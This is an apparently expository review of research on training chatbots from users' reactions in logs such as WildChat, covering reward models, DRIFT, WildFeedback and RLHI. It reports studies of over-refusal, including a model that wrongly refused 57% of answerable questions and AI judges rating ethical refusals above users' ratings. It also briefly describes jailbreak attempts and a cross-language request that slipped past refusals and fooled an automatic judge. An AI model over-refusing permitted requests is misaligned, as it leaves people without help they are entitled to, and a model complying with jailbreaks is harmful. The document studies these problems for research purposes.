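Explicit judgements show how strongly people dislike refusals. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 votes between pairs of replies on Chatbot Arena, the website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier, 88% accurate on test data, to label the rest.

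Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, and many of the rest were ties. Refusals citing missing information or ability won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 38%, so users seem to object much more to the missing help than to the warning. They were more forgiving of refusals when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, so the votes contain some information about whether a refusal was legitimate.

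In another experiment, reported in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), people rated how ethically appropriate a chatbot's replies were. The way the chatbot replied explained 21.9% of the variation in these ratings, while the intent behind the request explained only 0.04%. Direct refusals got the worst reactions, and partial help got reactions closest to those for full compliance.

People also dislike refusals that have nothing to do with safety. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 participants 18 exchanges each, with true answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones but still found them more satisfying than refusals. Explaining a refusal improved satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent. Rewarding a model for this kind of satisfaction would train it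 to guess when it lacked the answer.

### The same reaction, opposite labels

The table shows how a developer should label the replies to the dog owner and to the man who wanted the fake bank message.

| Request | Reply | User's reaction | Correct label for the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (plants that poison dogs) | Complied | Thanks the model | Good, if the answer is accurate |
| Legitimate | Refused | Tries to get around the refusal | Bad |
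| Legitimate | Refused | Leaves | Bad |
| Harmful (fake bank message) | Complied | Thanks the model | Bad |
| Harmful | Refused | Tries to get around the refusal | Good |
| Harmful | Refused | Leaves | Good |

Each reaction appears twice, with opposite labels. The label depends on whether the request was legitimate, and the reaction alone doesn't reveal that.

A jailbreak attempt would be some evidence of whether a refusal was justified if the dog owner and the fraudster behaved differently. Suppose 40 of every 100 refusals are over-refusals. If users try to get around 20% of both kinds, over-refusals still make up 40% of the refusals they try to get around, so the developer learns nothing about which requests were legitimate. If they try to get around 30% of over-refusals and 15% of justified refusals, the share rises to 57%. But users could also try to get around justified refusals more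 often, since a fraudster may be more persistent than a dog owner who can look up poisonous plants elsewhere. Kireyev's categories cover what users did after a refusal but not whether they deserved an answer, so they can't be used to calculate these two rates.

### What 572 labels changed

Peng and colleagues trained WildReward, a reward model, on about 186,000 WildChat replies, each labeled for how the user had received it. In a manual check, they noticed users complaining about refusals that had been correct. So they had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, reread the negative cases and decide whether each complaint was an unfair reaction to a justified refusal. This corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the total.

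They then trained the smaller version of WildReward, with 4 billion parameters, without this correction and compared it with the corrected version on a standard test. Each question offers two answers to the same request. The right choice is the refusal if the request is sensitive and the helpful answer if it is normal. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| | Prefers the refusal on sensitive requests | Prefers the helpful answer on normal requests |
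|---|---|---|
| With the refusal check | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without it | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Without the check, the model scored far below chance on sensitive requests and almost perfectly on normal ones, because it had learned to rate refusals lower in general. A model that always rated the helpful answer higher would score 0% on sensitive requests and 100% on normal ones.

The check made the model choose refusals more often, so it did worse on normal requests. But it also helped the model tell the two kinds of request apart. The average across the two columns rose from 63% without the check to 81% with it, while a model that always or never chose refusals would average 50%.

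These few labels probably had such a large effect because refusals rarely get positive labels otherwise. Users who accept a refusal seldom thank the model, and Peng and colleagues left out replies that drew no clear reaction. A justified refusal therefore entered the data mainly when someone complained about it. The size of the effect is less certain, because removing a separate step that added positive examples also lowered the score on sensitive requests, to 68.3%.

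Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage each kind of error does. If 50 of every 1,000 requests were harmful and the test's error rates applied, the check would prevent about 31 wrong choices on harmful requests and add about 238 on legitimate ones. It would then be worth having only if a mistake on a harmful request were at least eight times as bad as one on a legitimate request. That is easy to accept for instructions that could kill someone, but less so for a tasteless joke. The test also involved choosing between two prepared answers, so a chatbot trained with the reward model might refuse more or less often than these results suggest.

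### Who decides what is legitimate?

WildReward used another language model as the judge, and such judges rate refusals more favorably than users do. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the Chatbot Arena comparisons. The table shows the ratio of wins to losses for each type of reply.

| Type of reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
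| Ordinary answer | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| Refusal for lack of information or ability | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

The models and the users differed most on ethical refusals. Pasch suggests that the models treat refusals as good behaviour because developers train them to prioritise safety. The study doesn't establish who was right. Some users were presumably annoyed by justified refusals, and the models may have approved of refusals that helped nobody.

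The same leniency could have affected the check in WildReward. If gpt-oss-120b judged some over-refusals to be justified, the reward model would have learned to prefer them, which could account for part of the drop on normal requests. Peng and colleagues inspected 100 examples from their finished data and saw little noise, but only 572 of the 186,000 examples were corrections, so their sample probably contained none.

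Judges also disagree with each other. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems for detecting hate speech and found that their verdicts on the same content varied widely. It can be difficult even to decide whether a reply is a refusal. Kireyev's two automatic judges agreed on 89% of first replies overall, but for GPT-4o-mini in general traffic, the second judge labeled 82% of the first judge's refusals as compliance. Many of these were probably partial refusals, where the model declines one thing and offers another. Kireyev advises against using the labels as ground truth for training refusal detectors.

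A person reading the conversation can easily recognise some of an automatic judge's errors. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a case in which two models were asked in Telugu how to run an advertising campaign with an unauthorised deepfake of a brand's spokesperson. Both had refused the request in English. One answered the Telugu version with step-by-step advice and a short section on ethics at the end, and the automatic judge accepted the answer because it discussed ethics.

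A human judge can read the request but often lacks the facts needed to decide whether refusing it was right. A question about which medicines are dangerous together could come from a carer or a poisoner. If both write the same words, the model has to respond to them in the same way, so the judge has to consider what would happen if the model helped everyone who sent that message. This depends on how many of them mean harm, how much damage they could do and whether they could find the answer elsewhere. Reasonable people will weigh these factors differently.

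Companies also change their rules. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked refusals by OpenAI and DeepSeek models on more than 400 social issues and could detect policy changes that the companies hadn't announced. A refusal that followed the rules when a user received it may break them by the time a developer trains on the log. Developers therefore need to check old labels that mark refusals as justified against the current policy.

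### Using the attempts in training

A user's reaction can help a developer find refusals worth reviewing, even when it can't show whether the refusal was right. Reviewers can't read millions of conversations, most of which contain no refusal, but a search for refusals that users contested would produce a much shorter list. Reviewers could then judge each request without seeing what the user did next, so that the user's persistence or rudeness doesn't affect their decision. This review would also guard against organised false complaints meant to weaken a model's refusals.

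When the reviewers find an over-refusal, the developer can pair it with a helpful answer and train the model to prefer the answer. If a refusal was justified, it becomes the preferred reply instead. Some of these pairs may already exist, because the randomness that Kireyev exploited has often led the same model to refuse one request and fulfill a nearly identical one.

The review will miss over-refusals that users accepted, as when the dog owner gives up and calls a vet. Benchmarks can catch some of these because they don't depend on user complaints. XSTest, published by Paul Röttger and colleagues in 2024, tests for exaggerated safety behaviour. OR-Bench, by Justin Cui and colleagues, measures how often models refuse harmless requests, and Nahar and colleagues report that its results differed substantially between model families.

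Over-refusal benchmarks need to be paired with a test that uses harmful requests, because a model that never refuses would get a perfect score. The version of WildReward without the refusal check would have looked excellent if it had been tested only on normal requests. On tests of factual accuracy, a model can score well by refusing too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a version of Llama 3.1 that had the lowest rate of false answers in one test but wrongly refused 57% of the answerable questions.

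A developer can also use real jailbreak attempts as safety data. Researchers often study carefully optimised attacks, but Grosse and Ebert point out that ordinary users may not optimise theirs. Real attempts therefore show which requests people persist with and where the model complies. The successful attempts are the most useful, and a developer could find them by searching for thanks after risky requests. The developer could then confirm that the model should have refused and add a refusal as the better reply. The student who was only testing the chatbot may contribute as much as someone who wanted the answer, because anyone could exploit the weakness she finds.

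But a model trained only on refusals to such requests may start refusing anything that resembles them, including the crime writer's murder scene. The training data also needs legitimate requests that look similar, each with a helpful answer.

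## Turning cues into labels and reward models

Once developers have found a fair complaint, they can use it to change the model. The simplest methods record only that the user disliked the response. When the tenant objects to the threatening letter because she has to stay on good terms with her landlord, such a method stores the letter, the label "bad" and the conversation up to her request, but not her reason for objecting.

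Training can then make the threatening letter less likely, but the label doesn't indicate what should replace it. Suppose the model writes a threatening letter 50% of the time, a lecture on tenants' rights 40% and a friendly letter 10%. If training cuts the threatening letter to 20% and the other two grow in proportion, the lecture rises to 64% and the friendly letter to only 16%. The developer needs a better answer to reinforce, and polarity-based methods differ mainly in where they get one.

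### A game with a shared goal

One option is to ignore the complaints and reinforce only what people accepted. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, using a game that crowdworkers played with IDEFICS2-8B, an open model that handles text and images. The player and the model see the same ten abstract figures in different orders. Only the player knows which three to five are the targets, but the model has to select them. The player might write "select two men" and then ask the model to undo one of its choices. They win when the model has selected all the targets and nothing else, and lose if this takes more than 20 turns.

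The method, Respect, works in rounds:

1. The model plays about 330 games with people.
2. The original IDEFICS2-8B, without any training on the game, rereads each move along with what the player wrote next, and labels the reaction positive or negative. It doesn't see the targets or find out who won.
3. The researchers retrain the player model on the moves labelled positive in all rounds so far, and discard the rest.
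4. The new model plays the next round.

Over six rounds, the share of games completed rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. To test whether players had just learned to write descriptions that suited the model, Chen and colleagues brought back the original model alongside the final one. The original still completed only 33% of its games. Pairs of people completed all of theirs, so the trained model had room to improve.

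The labels were good enough for this because the model could interpret people's reactions even when it couldn't yet do the task. Chen and colleagues argue that such reactions use a small and familiar part of language. A phrase like "not again" means much the same whichever figure the model picked. Human annotators checked a sample and found that more than 90% of the moves labelled positive had drawn a positive or neutral reaction.

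The shared goal also makes most of the assumptions that are unreliable in ordinary chat hold in the game. A player wins only if the model selects the right figures, so she has no reason to praise a wrong choice. She has to keep writing until the game ends, which removes most of the ambiguity of silence. The game contains no harmful requests. If she moves on to another target, she has probably accepted the last selection, whereas a chatbot user who changes the subject may have given up. The researchers could also check progress by counting completed games, which doesn't depend on anyone's reactions.

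Even here, complaints did not improve training. Chen and colleagues tried two other methods that also used the negative moves. One, a simple form of reinforcement learning, gave a positive move a reward of 1 and a negative move −0.1. The other, KTO, trains on single answers marked good or bad. Both did worse than training on the positive moves alone, and one version of KTO broke down and produced malformed commands such as "Deselect select". The researchers point out that a penalty suppresses one action without showing the right one. Ten figures allow 1,024 possible selections, so ruling one out leaves 1,023.

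A chatbot developer can't easily copy the positive-only approach. Praise makes up about 1% of follow-up messages in WildChat, and some of it rewards the model for complying with improper requests. To learn from the much larger number of complaints, the developer has to find a better answer for each one.

### Borrowing the better answer

Shi and colleagues had a stronger model write the preferred answer. Their dataset, WildFeedback, starts with the dissatisfied turns that GPT-4o found in WildChat. For each one, the conversation up to the disappointing answer becomes the request, and that answer becomes the rejected one. GPT-4o then summarises what the user wanted and writes a preferred answer with this summary as an instruction. It is also told to keep the answer safe, because some users want harmful things. The tenant's complaint would yield a pair in which the threatening letter is rejected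 and a new, friendly one is preferred. This process produced 20,281 pairs.

Because of the summary, WildFeedback uses more than polarity. The tenant's reason influences how GPT-4o writes the new letter, although training uses only the finished pair.

Shi and colleagues first trained three small chatbots to imitate the preferred answers, then trained them with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same chatbots on about 20,000 requests from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. GPT-4o wrote two answers to each request and picked the better one, without using any user reactions. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical questions.

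| Chatbot | Before training | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 15.4% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| LLaMA 3 | 20.6% | 32.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2 | 24.9% | 27.6% | 27.9% |

Most of the improvement evidently came from learning from GPT-4o, since UltraFeedback produced nearly all of it without any user reactions. UltraFeedback was also slightly ahead on several other measures, including two of the three for Qwen 2, although Shi and colleagues write that WildFeedback consistently did better.

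User reactions mattered more in two other tests. In one, each chatbot wrote both answers itself, one with the summary and one without. Qwen 2 then reached 36.1% on Arena-Hard, compared with 29.2% for a version trained on its own answers to UltraFeedback requests. The other test used 540 WildChat cases held out of training. GPT-4o rated LLaMA 3 trained on WildFeedback above the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of cases and below it in 38.8%. This test is more relevant to a chatbot developer, but its questions also resemble the WildFeedback training data more closely.

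### Sampling the better answer from the model itself

Wang and colleagues designed DRIFT for developers who don't want to depend on a stronger model. The answer that disappointed the user is again the rejected one. The preferred answer is a fresh one from the model in training, and DRIFT doesn't check that it is better. In each round, the model first writes all the fresh answers and then trains on the pairs with the DPO loss, which is −log σ(*s*) for each pair. To find the margin *s*, take the logarithm of how many times as likely each answer is as under the frozen reference model. Then subtract the rejected answer's logarithm from the preferred one's and multiply by *β*. The margin therefore measures how far training has already moved the model towards the new answer and away from the old one. For one pair, the training algorithm changes the model's weights in the direction

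$$\beta\,\sigma(-s)\,(g^+-g^-)$$

*g⁺* is the gradient for the fresh letter, the change in the weights that raises its log-probability fastest, and *g⁻* is the gradient for the threatening letter. The first term in the brackets makes the fresh letter more likely, and the second makes the threatening letter less likely. The factor σ(−*s*) sets the size of the step. If the model starts out identical to the reference model, *s* is 0 and the factor is 0.5. If training then makes the fresh letter 20 times as likely and the threatening one a twentieth as likely, *s* rises to 0.6 with *β* = 0.1, the value that Wang and colleagues used. The factor falls to 0.35, so the tenant's complaint affects the model about 30% less than at first.

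Wang and colleagues argue that fresh preferred answers keep this training signal from fading. They contrast DRIFT with SPIN, an earlier method that instead prefers a fixed set of good answers and rejects the model's own fresh ones. If SPIN succeeds, the model's answers come to resemble the fixed ones, so the two terms in the brackets cancel out on average and learning stops. DRIFT avoids this because its rejected answers are real failures, which the model should resemble less and less as it improves.

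They also prove that DRIFT's updates don't shrink to nothing, provided that enough pairs keep a sizeable σ(−*s*) and the two answers pull the weights in different directions. But a large update isn't necessarily a good one. Their second theorem is that small updates improve the model on average, but it assumes that some of the fresh answers are better than the rejected ones and that learning from those helps. The proof leaves out the remaining pairs, which could make the model worse. Experiments therefore have to show whether the fresh letter is better for the tenant.

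The researchers first trained on answer pairs from 491 conversations in which a user was dissatisfied with one answer and satisfied with a revised one. They then ran two rounds of DRIFT on about 11,000 dissatisfied cases. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on two benchmarks, WildBench and AlpacaEval 2. IterDPO, a competing method, uses the model's own answers as both the preferred and the rejected answer in each pair. SPIN had only about 4,000 cases because satisfied users are rarer.

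| Qwen2.5-7B | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| After the 491 pairs | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| SPIN, two rounds | 37.9 | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| IterDPO, two rounds | 46.2 | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| DRIFT, two rounds | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |

DRIFT raised the smaller model's score by 3 points on WildBench (a relative improvement of 6.23%, according to Wang and colleagues) and by about 9 points on AlpacaEval 2. More than half of the AlpacaEval 2 gain came from the 491 starting pairs. Adjusting for length, to correct for judges' preference for long answers, reduced that gain to 3 points, more than three quarters of which came from those pairs. The larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from 55.1 to 58.4 on WildBench and from 36.7% to 48.8% on AlpacaEval 2, but its answers grew about 23% longer. Its length-adjusted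 win rate rose by only 2 points, slightly less than it did with the 491 pairs alone.

In these experiments, the model was given the user's complaint and an instruction to improve when it wrote the fresh answer. When the researchers removed both, DRIFT scored nearly as well as before (51.0 on WildBench and 45.5% on AlpacaEval 2 after two rounds), so whether the feedback was positive or negative was apparently enough information for this method.

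It's less clear that the method needed feedback from users at all. About three quarters of WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and a later version of that model scored only 30.0 on WildBench in the leaderboard that Wang and colleagues print. Qwen2.5-7B scored 48.7 before training, so its new answers would usually have been better than the old ones even if nobody had complained. This could also explain why SPIN's score fell by 11 points, because learning to imitate a weaker chatbot would make the model worse, while a fading signal would have left it roughly where it was.

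Running DRIFT with randomly chosen old answers as the rejected ones would be a good test of how much the complaints contribute. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test, but they did run DRIFT on UltraFeedback, where the rejected answers had low GPT-4 scores instead of user complaints. Qwen2.5-14B gained more on WildBench from this data (4.2 points) than from user dissatisfaction (3.3 points). The highest figures in the paper's abstract, 7.61% and 12.29%, come from the UltraFeedback experiment.

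### Training a reward model on single reactions

DRIFT can learn only from requests that drew a complaint. WildReward, the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on WildChat reactions, can score answers to new requests too. To label its training data, they had gpt-oss-120b sort each follow-up message into one of five levels of satisfaction:

| Level | Example of the user's next message |
|---|---|
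| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." |
| Neutral ambiguity | "Okay, next question." |
| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." |

The tenant's objection to the threatening letter would probably count as error correction, since it points to something the letter should have accounted for.

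Peng and colleagues then looked for satisfied users among the neutral cases. They reasoned that if a user reacts positively at one point in a conversation, the answers just before and after it on the same topic were probably good too. They relabelled a neutral case as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and a program rated the two user messages as similar enough. This added about 12,310 positive cases, an increase of 29%. Of the 20 cases they read, 18 supported the idea, but such a small sample leaves a lot of doubt. They also ran the check for justified refusals and removed the remaining neutral cases.

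In Respect, by contrast, treating neutral reactions as a separate class didn't help, and Chen and colleagues found that more data with slightly noisier labels worked better. A neutral message in their game usually meant that the player was carrying on, whereas most neutral messages in WildChat were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting follow-up prompts as positive unless they try to fix the previous answer. It reports no results, and at WildChat's rates, the scheme would risk labelling many answers as good just because the user had another question.

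Some of WildReward's labels may not come from users. When a user's message is unclear, the instructions to gpt-oss-120b allow it to look at the answer and mark a good one as positive engagement or a poor one as explicit rejection. Any label assigned this way trained WildReward on gpt-oss-120b's rating of the answer. Peng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

With the neutral cases gone, four levels remain, numbered from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). The reward model reads the conversation, the request and the answer, together called *x*, and estimates the probability that the user's reaction *y* is above each of the first three levels. Training minimises

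$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{3}\Big[\mathbb{I}(y>k)\log P(y>k\mid x)+\big(1-\mathbb{I}(y>k)\big)\log\big(1-P(y>k\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where 𝕀(*y* > *k*) is 1 if the reaction was above level *k* and 0 otherwise. The loss treats one reaction as the answers to three yes-or-no questions. The score for an answer is the expected level:

$$R(x)=1+\sum_{k=1}^{3}P(y>k\mid x)$$

Suppose the reward model assigns the threatening letter probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 of exceeding levels 1, 2 and 3. The score is 1 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.6. These probabilities imply a 10% chance of explicit rejection, 30% of error correction, 50% of positive engagement and 10% of explicit satisfaction.

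The tenant's reaction was at level 2, so the correct answers to the three questions are yes, no and no. The loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.4 − log 0.9, or about 1.13. Most of it comes from the middle question, where the model gave a probability of 0.6 to something that didn't happen. Training therefore mainly lowers the second probability, which lowers the letter's score. Similar letters, including those for other tenants, will also score lower. The complaint affects the chatbot only later, when the developer uses these scores to train it.

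Unlike the Bradley-Terry method, which learns only which of two answers is better, WildReward needs no pairs, and its scores should be comparable between requests. In a test on 948 WildChat cases, it distinguished well-received answers from badly received ones much better than conventional reward models did. The test favoured WildReward, though, because the test labels came from a process similar to the one that produced its training data.

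The loss does not assume any particular distance between levels, but in the score, moving from rejection to correction adds as much as moving from correction to positive engagement. An angry rejection also lowers an answer's score more than a calm correction does, even if the calm user reported the more serious mistake.

### Where WildReward leads and trails

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight reward models that other teams had trained, typically on large sets of preference pairs. The table gives percentages.

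| Test | WildReward-8B | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| PPE Human | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |
| RM-Bench Easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |

WildReward leads on the two tests that require a reward model to favour correct answers. RM-Bench Hard checks whether the model chooses the right answer when length and style favour the wrong one, and three of the rivals scored below 50% on it. Peng and colleagues suggest that WildReward resists this bias because real users complain about long answers that are wrong. But WildReward is built on Qwen3, which is newer than the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models behind most of its rivals, so the comparison isn't like for like. Training Qwen3 on ordinary preference pairs would show how much of the lead comes from the user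 reactions.

WildReward did worse on PPE Human, which tests whether a model can predict which of two answers people will choose. This is surprising for a model trained on human reactions, although choosing between two answers is a different task from reacting to one.

The researchers also tested whether having more users helps. They built two series of training sets, matched in size but with ten times as many users in one series, and the sets with more users gave better reward models at every size. The additional users may have provided more varied opinions, as Peng and colleagues suggest. They would also have provided more varied requests, since a set with few users contains more messages from each person, often on the same subject.

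Finally, they used WildReward to train a chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 20,000 requests. The chatbot wrote eight answers to each request, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair for DPO. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, scored the answers. The largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2 (from 33.1 to 41.3, adjusted for length) and Arena-Hard (from 55.7 to 63.5). Scores on two sets of mathematics problems rose by 4.3 and 2.0 points.

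The gain nearly disappeared when the chatbot wrote all its answers before training instead of during it, with the average reaching only 58.6. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model changing during training, so that the prepared answers no longer resembled what it would write. The result supports Wang and colleagues' preference for fresh answers, though part of the difference may come from the prepared version having four answers per request to choose from instead of eight.

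### When raw polarity failed

Liu and colleagues tested a more direct use of polarity. They used GPT-4o-mini to find praise and complaints in the two public logs, then trained two chatbots with KTO to produce more of the praised answers and fewer of the criticised ones. The tenant's threatening letter would be labelled an undesirable answer in this data. The desirable answers would be praised responses to other people's requests, and the data might never include the friendly letter she wanted.

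| Training | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on LMSYS reactions | 6.09 | 21.3 | 3.88 | −18.8 |
| KTO on WildChat reactions | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |

MT-Bench contains 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench contains longer and harder requests from real users. Vicuna-7B's score barely changed on MT-Bench and fell on WildBench. The smaller WildBench drop, of 1.7 points, could be chance. Liu and colleagues give no range for the KTO results, but when they trained Vicuna-7B in other ways, repeated runs varied by 1 to 3 points. The 4.7-point drop after training on LMSYS reactions is less likely to be chance.

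But Mistral-7B improved, especially on WildChat reactions. Its very low starting scores suggest that it had learned little about answering as a chatbot, so even mediocre examples could help. Vicuna-7B already chatted about as well as many models in the LMSYS log, so it had less to learn from their praised answers.

The labels were also often wrong. When GPT-4o-mini had to distinguish praise, complaints and neutral messages in whole conversations, only about 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise, and only 30% of those it labelled as complaints were complaints. Its precision was 61% when it only had to find feedback of any kind. These results are hard to reconcile, but both imply many wrong labels. Some of the correctly labelled praise would also have come from users encouraging a jailbroken model.

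### What the successes have in common

In every successful case, the model had a better answer to learn from. Respect used moves that players had accepted. WildFeedback used new answers from GPT-4o, DRIFT used new answers from the model itself, and WildReward picked the best of eight answers. KTO could use only old answers, and the praised ones were few, often mislabelled and sometimes harmful. Accurate labels probably helped too, since Respect and WildReward both labelled carefully.

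However, the studies differ in too many other ways to show how much each factor mattered.

| Method | Chatbot trained | Whose answers users reacted to | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | IDEFICS2-8B | Its own | Games completed with people |
| WildFeedback | Phi 3, LLaMA 3, Qwen 2 | ChatGPT | Comparisons judged by GPT-4 models |
| DRIFT | Qwen2.5 | ChatGPT | WildBench and AlpacaEval 2 |
| WildReward | Llama 3.1 | ChatGPT | Six benchmarks |
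| KTO | Vicuna, Mistral | Many models (LMSYS) or ChatGPT (WildChat) | MT-Bench and WildBench |

Even on the same benchmark, WildBench, a DRIFT score of 51.7 can't be compared with a KTO score of 24.3, because Liu and colleagues used only 500 of the 1,024 questions and gave the judge MT-Bench's instructions. In their tests, three versions of Vicuna-7B scored 30.5, 31.1 and 27.1 with MT-Bench's instructions, but 4.6, 4.8 and 0.1 with WildBench's own. The ranking was the same with both sets of instructions.

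Comparisons within a single study are the most informative. Respect used the same model, players and game for every training method, and the versions that used complaints did worse than those that ignored them. WildReward used the same reward model throughout, and the chatbot improved much more when it wrote its answers during training.

Respect is also the only one of the five studies that trained a model on reactions to its own behaviour and then tested the new version with people. The four chat studies all used reactions to other chatbots, mostly older ones. A company with a live chatbot could follow Respect's procedure more closely by training on its users' latest complaints, releasing the new model to some users, and comparing it with the old one over the same weeks. It would still need a measure of success as independent as a completed game.

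## Learning from what the user says was wrong

A user asks a chatbot whether water is wet and tells it to answer YES or NO. It replies, "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." A developer who records only that this message is negative may train the model away from "YES", even though that word was right. But the user also identified the mistake, which was adding words after "YES".

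A model should therefore learn more from the content of feedback than from whether the feedback is positive or negative, but the evidence is less clear. In DRIFT, for example, removing the complaint from the model's instructions barely changed the results. Other researchers have used the content more directly, either by having a model rewrite the criticised answer or by identifying which words in the answer the complaint applies to.

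### Rewriting the answer

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new versions of answers that had drawn complaints. It saw only the user's request in one condition, and also the old answer and the complaint in the other. For the tenant, it would write a new letter about the boiler in the first condition and a friendly one in the second. The researchers then trained Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B to give the new answers to the original requests, using about 20,000 conversations in each condition. For comparison, they also trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen requests. The table gives averages over five training runs.

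| Training data | Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | Vicuna-7B, WildBench | Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | Mistral-7B, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| WildChat, random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| WildChat, rewritten without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| WildChat, rewritten with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |
| LMSYS, random requests | 6.37 | 28.9 | 6.02 | 49.0 |
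| LMSYS, rewritten without the complaint | 6.53 | 28.7 | 5.87 | 49.0 |
| LMSYS, rewritten with the complaint | 6.68 | 24.5 | 5.86 | 41.5 |

Using the complaint raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four comparisons and made no difference in the fourth. On WildBench, it lowered the score every time. Vicuna-7B ended up worse than before training, and Mistral-7B lost 20 points with WildChat data.

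Selecting requests that drew complaints didn't help either. On WildBench, random requests worked at least as well as those that drew complaints in all four comparisons, though only one difference was clearly more than chance. On MT-Bench, requests that drew complaints worked better for Vicuna-7B but worse for Mistral-7B.

Liu and colleagues suggest that targeted corrections may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones, or that the training may teach a model to infer unspoken wishes, which does harm when the instructions are already clear. For example, guessing that a tenant wants to stay on good terms with her landlord is useful if she asks only for "a letter about my boiler", but it could spoil the letter if she asks for a firm one of under 100 words that cites the repair clause. WildBench requests are both harder and about five times as long as those in MT-Bench, so the experiment can't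 separate the two explanations. A better test would use short, hard questions and long, easy ones.

The rewrites may also have been poor. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to compare each pair of new answers. Given only the original request, the model rated the answer written with the complaint higher in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. This is partly expected, because the original request didn't mention what the user later asked for. But even when the model was also given the complaint, it rated that answer higher in only 48% and 44% of cases. Some rewrites may have fixed the fault but left out the rest of the answer. For instance, a user who asks for a plot and then for labels on it might get only the changed line of code, which is a bad answer to the original request.

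### Rewrites that pass a filter

Researchers at Meta had more success with rewriting in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, using a method they call reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They used GPT-4o to find WildChat messages in which the user tried again and gave some feedback. These made up about 27% of all user messages. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct revise the criticised answers using this feedback, then trained it with DPO to prefer its revisions to the originals. During training, they also gave the model a persona, a short summary of the preferences suggested by the user's other conversations.

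The researchers compared this with a version that wrote new answers without access to the old answer or the feedback. For the first column below, a language model (o3) simulated 100 WildChat users and compared each new answer with ChatGPT's original.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Win rate, judged as the user | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% | 20.9% | 21.3 |
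| Rewrites without the feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with the feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement came from training on rewrites of any kind. The content of the feedback added about six points when the judge considered a particular user's preferences, but about one point or less on the standard benchmarks. It did not hurt performance, as it had in Liu and colleagues' WildBench tests.

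Filtering may explain much of that difference. The Meta team discarded any revision that a reward model scored below the original answer, and removed low-quality examples. Without these filters, the gain over the untrained model shrank from about 23 points to 2.5 on the user-based test and from about 18 to 3.3 on the standard ones. Liu and colleagues describe no such filter. They trained their models only to imitate the new answers, whereas DPO also pushes a model away from the old ones.

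In the Meta data, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with Llama's to avoid training on ChatGPT's output, but they kept the users' messages. A user who told ChatGPT to add statistics might therefore appear to be criticising a Llama answer that already contains them. The filters presumably remove some of these mismatches.

They also tried a narrower kind of feedback on 10,000 faulty solutions to math problems. Simulated users pointed to the wrong step without correcting it, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the revised solutions raised the model's average on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. Human annotators had already located the errors, so the simulated users were much more reliable than real ones. The researchers don't report benchmark results for training on solutions revised without these comments.

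### Rescoring the original answer

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use self-distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions it makes after reading extra information, in this case the user's next message. This method doesn't involve writing a new answer.

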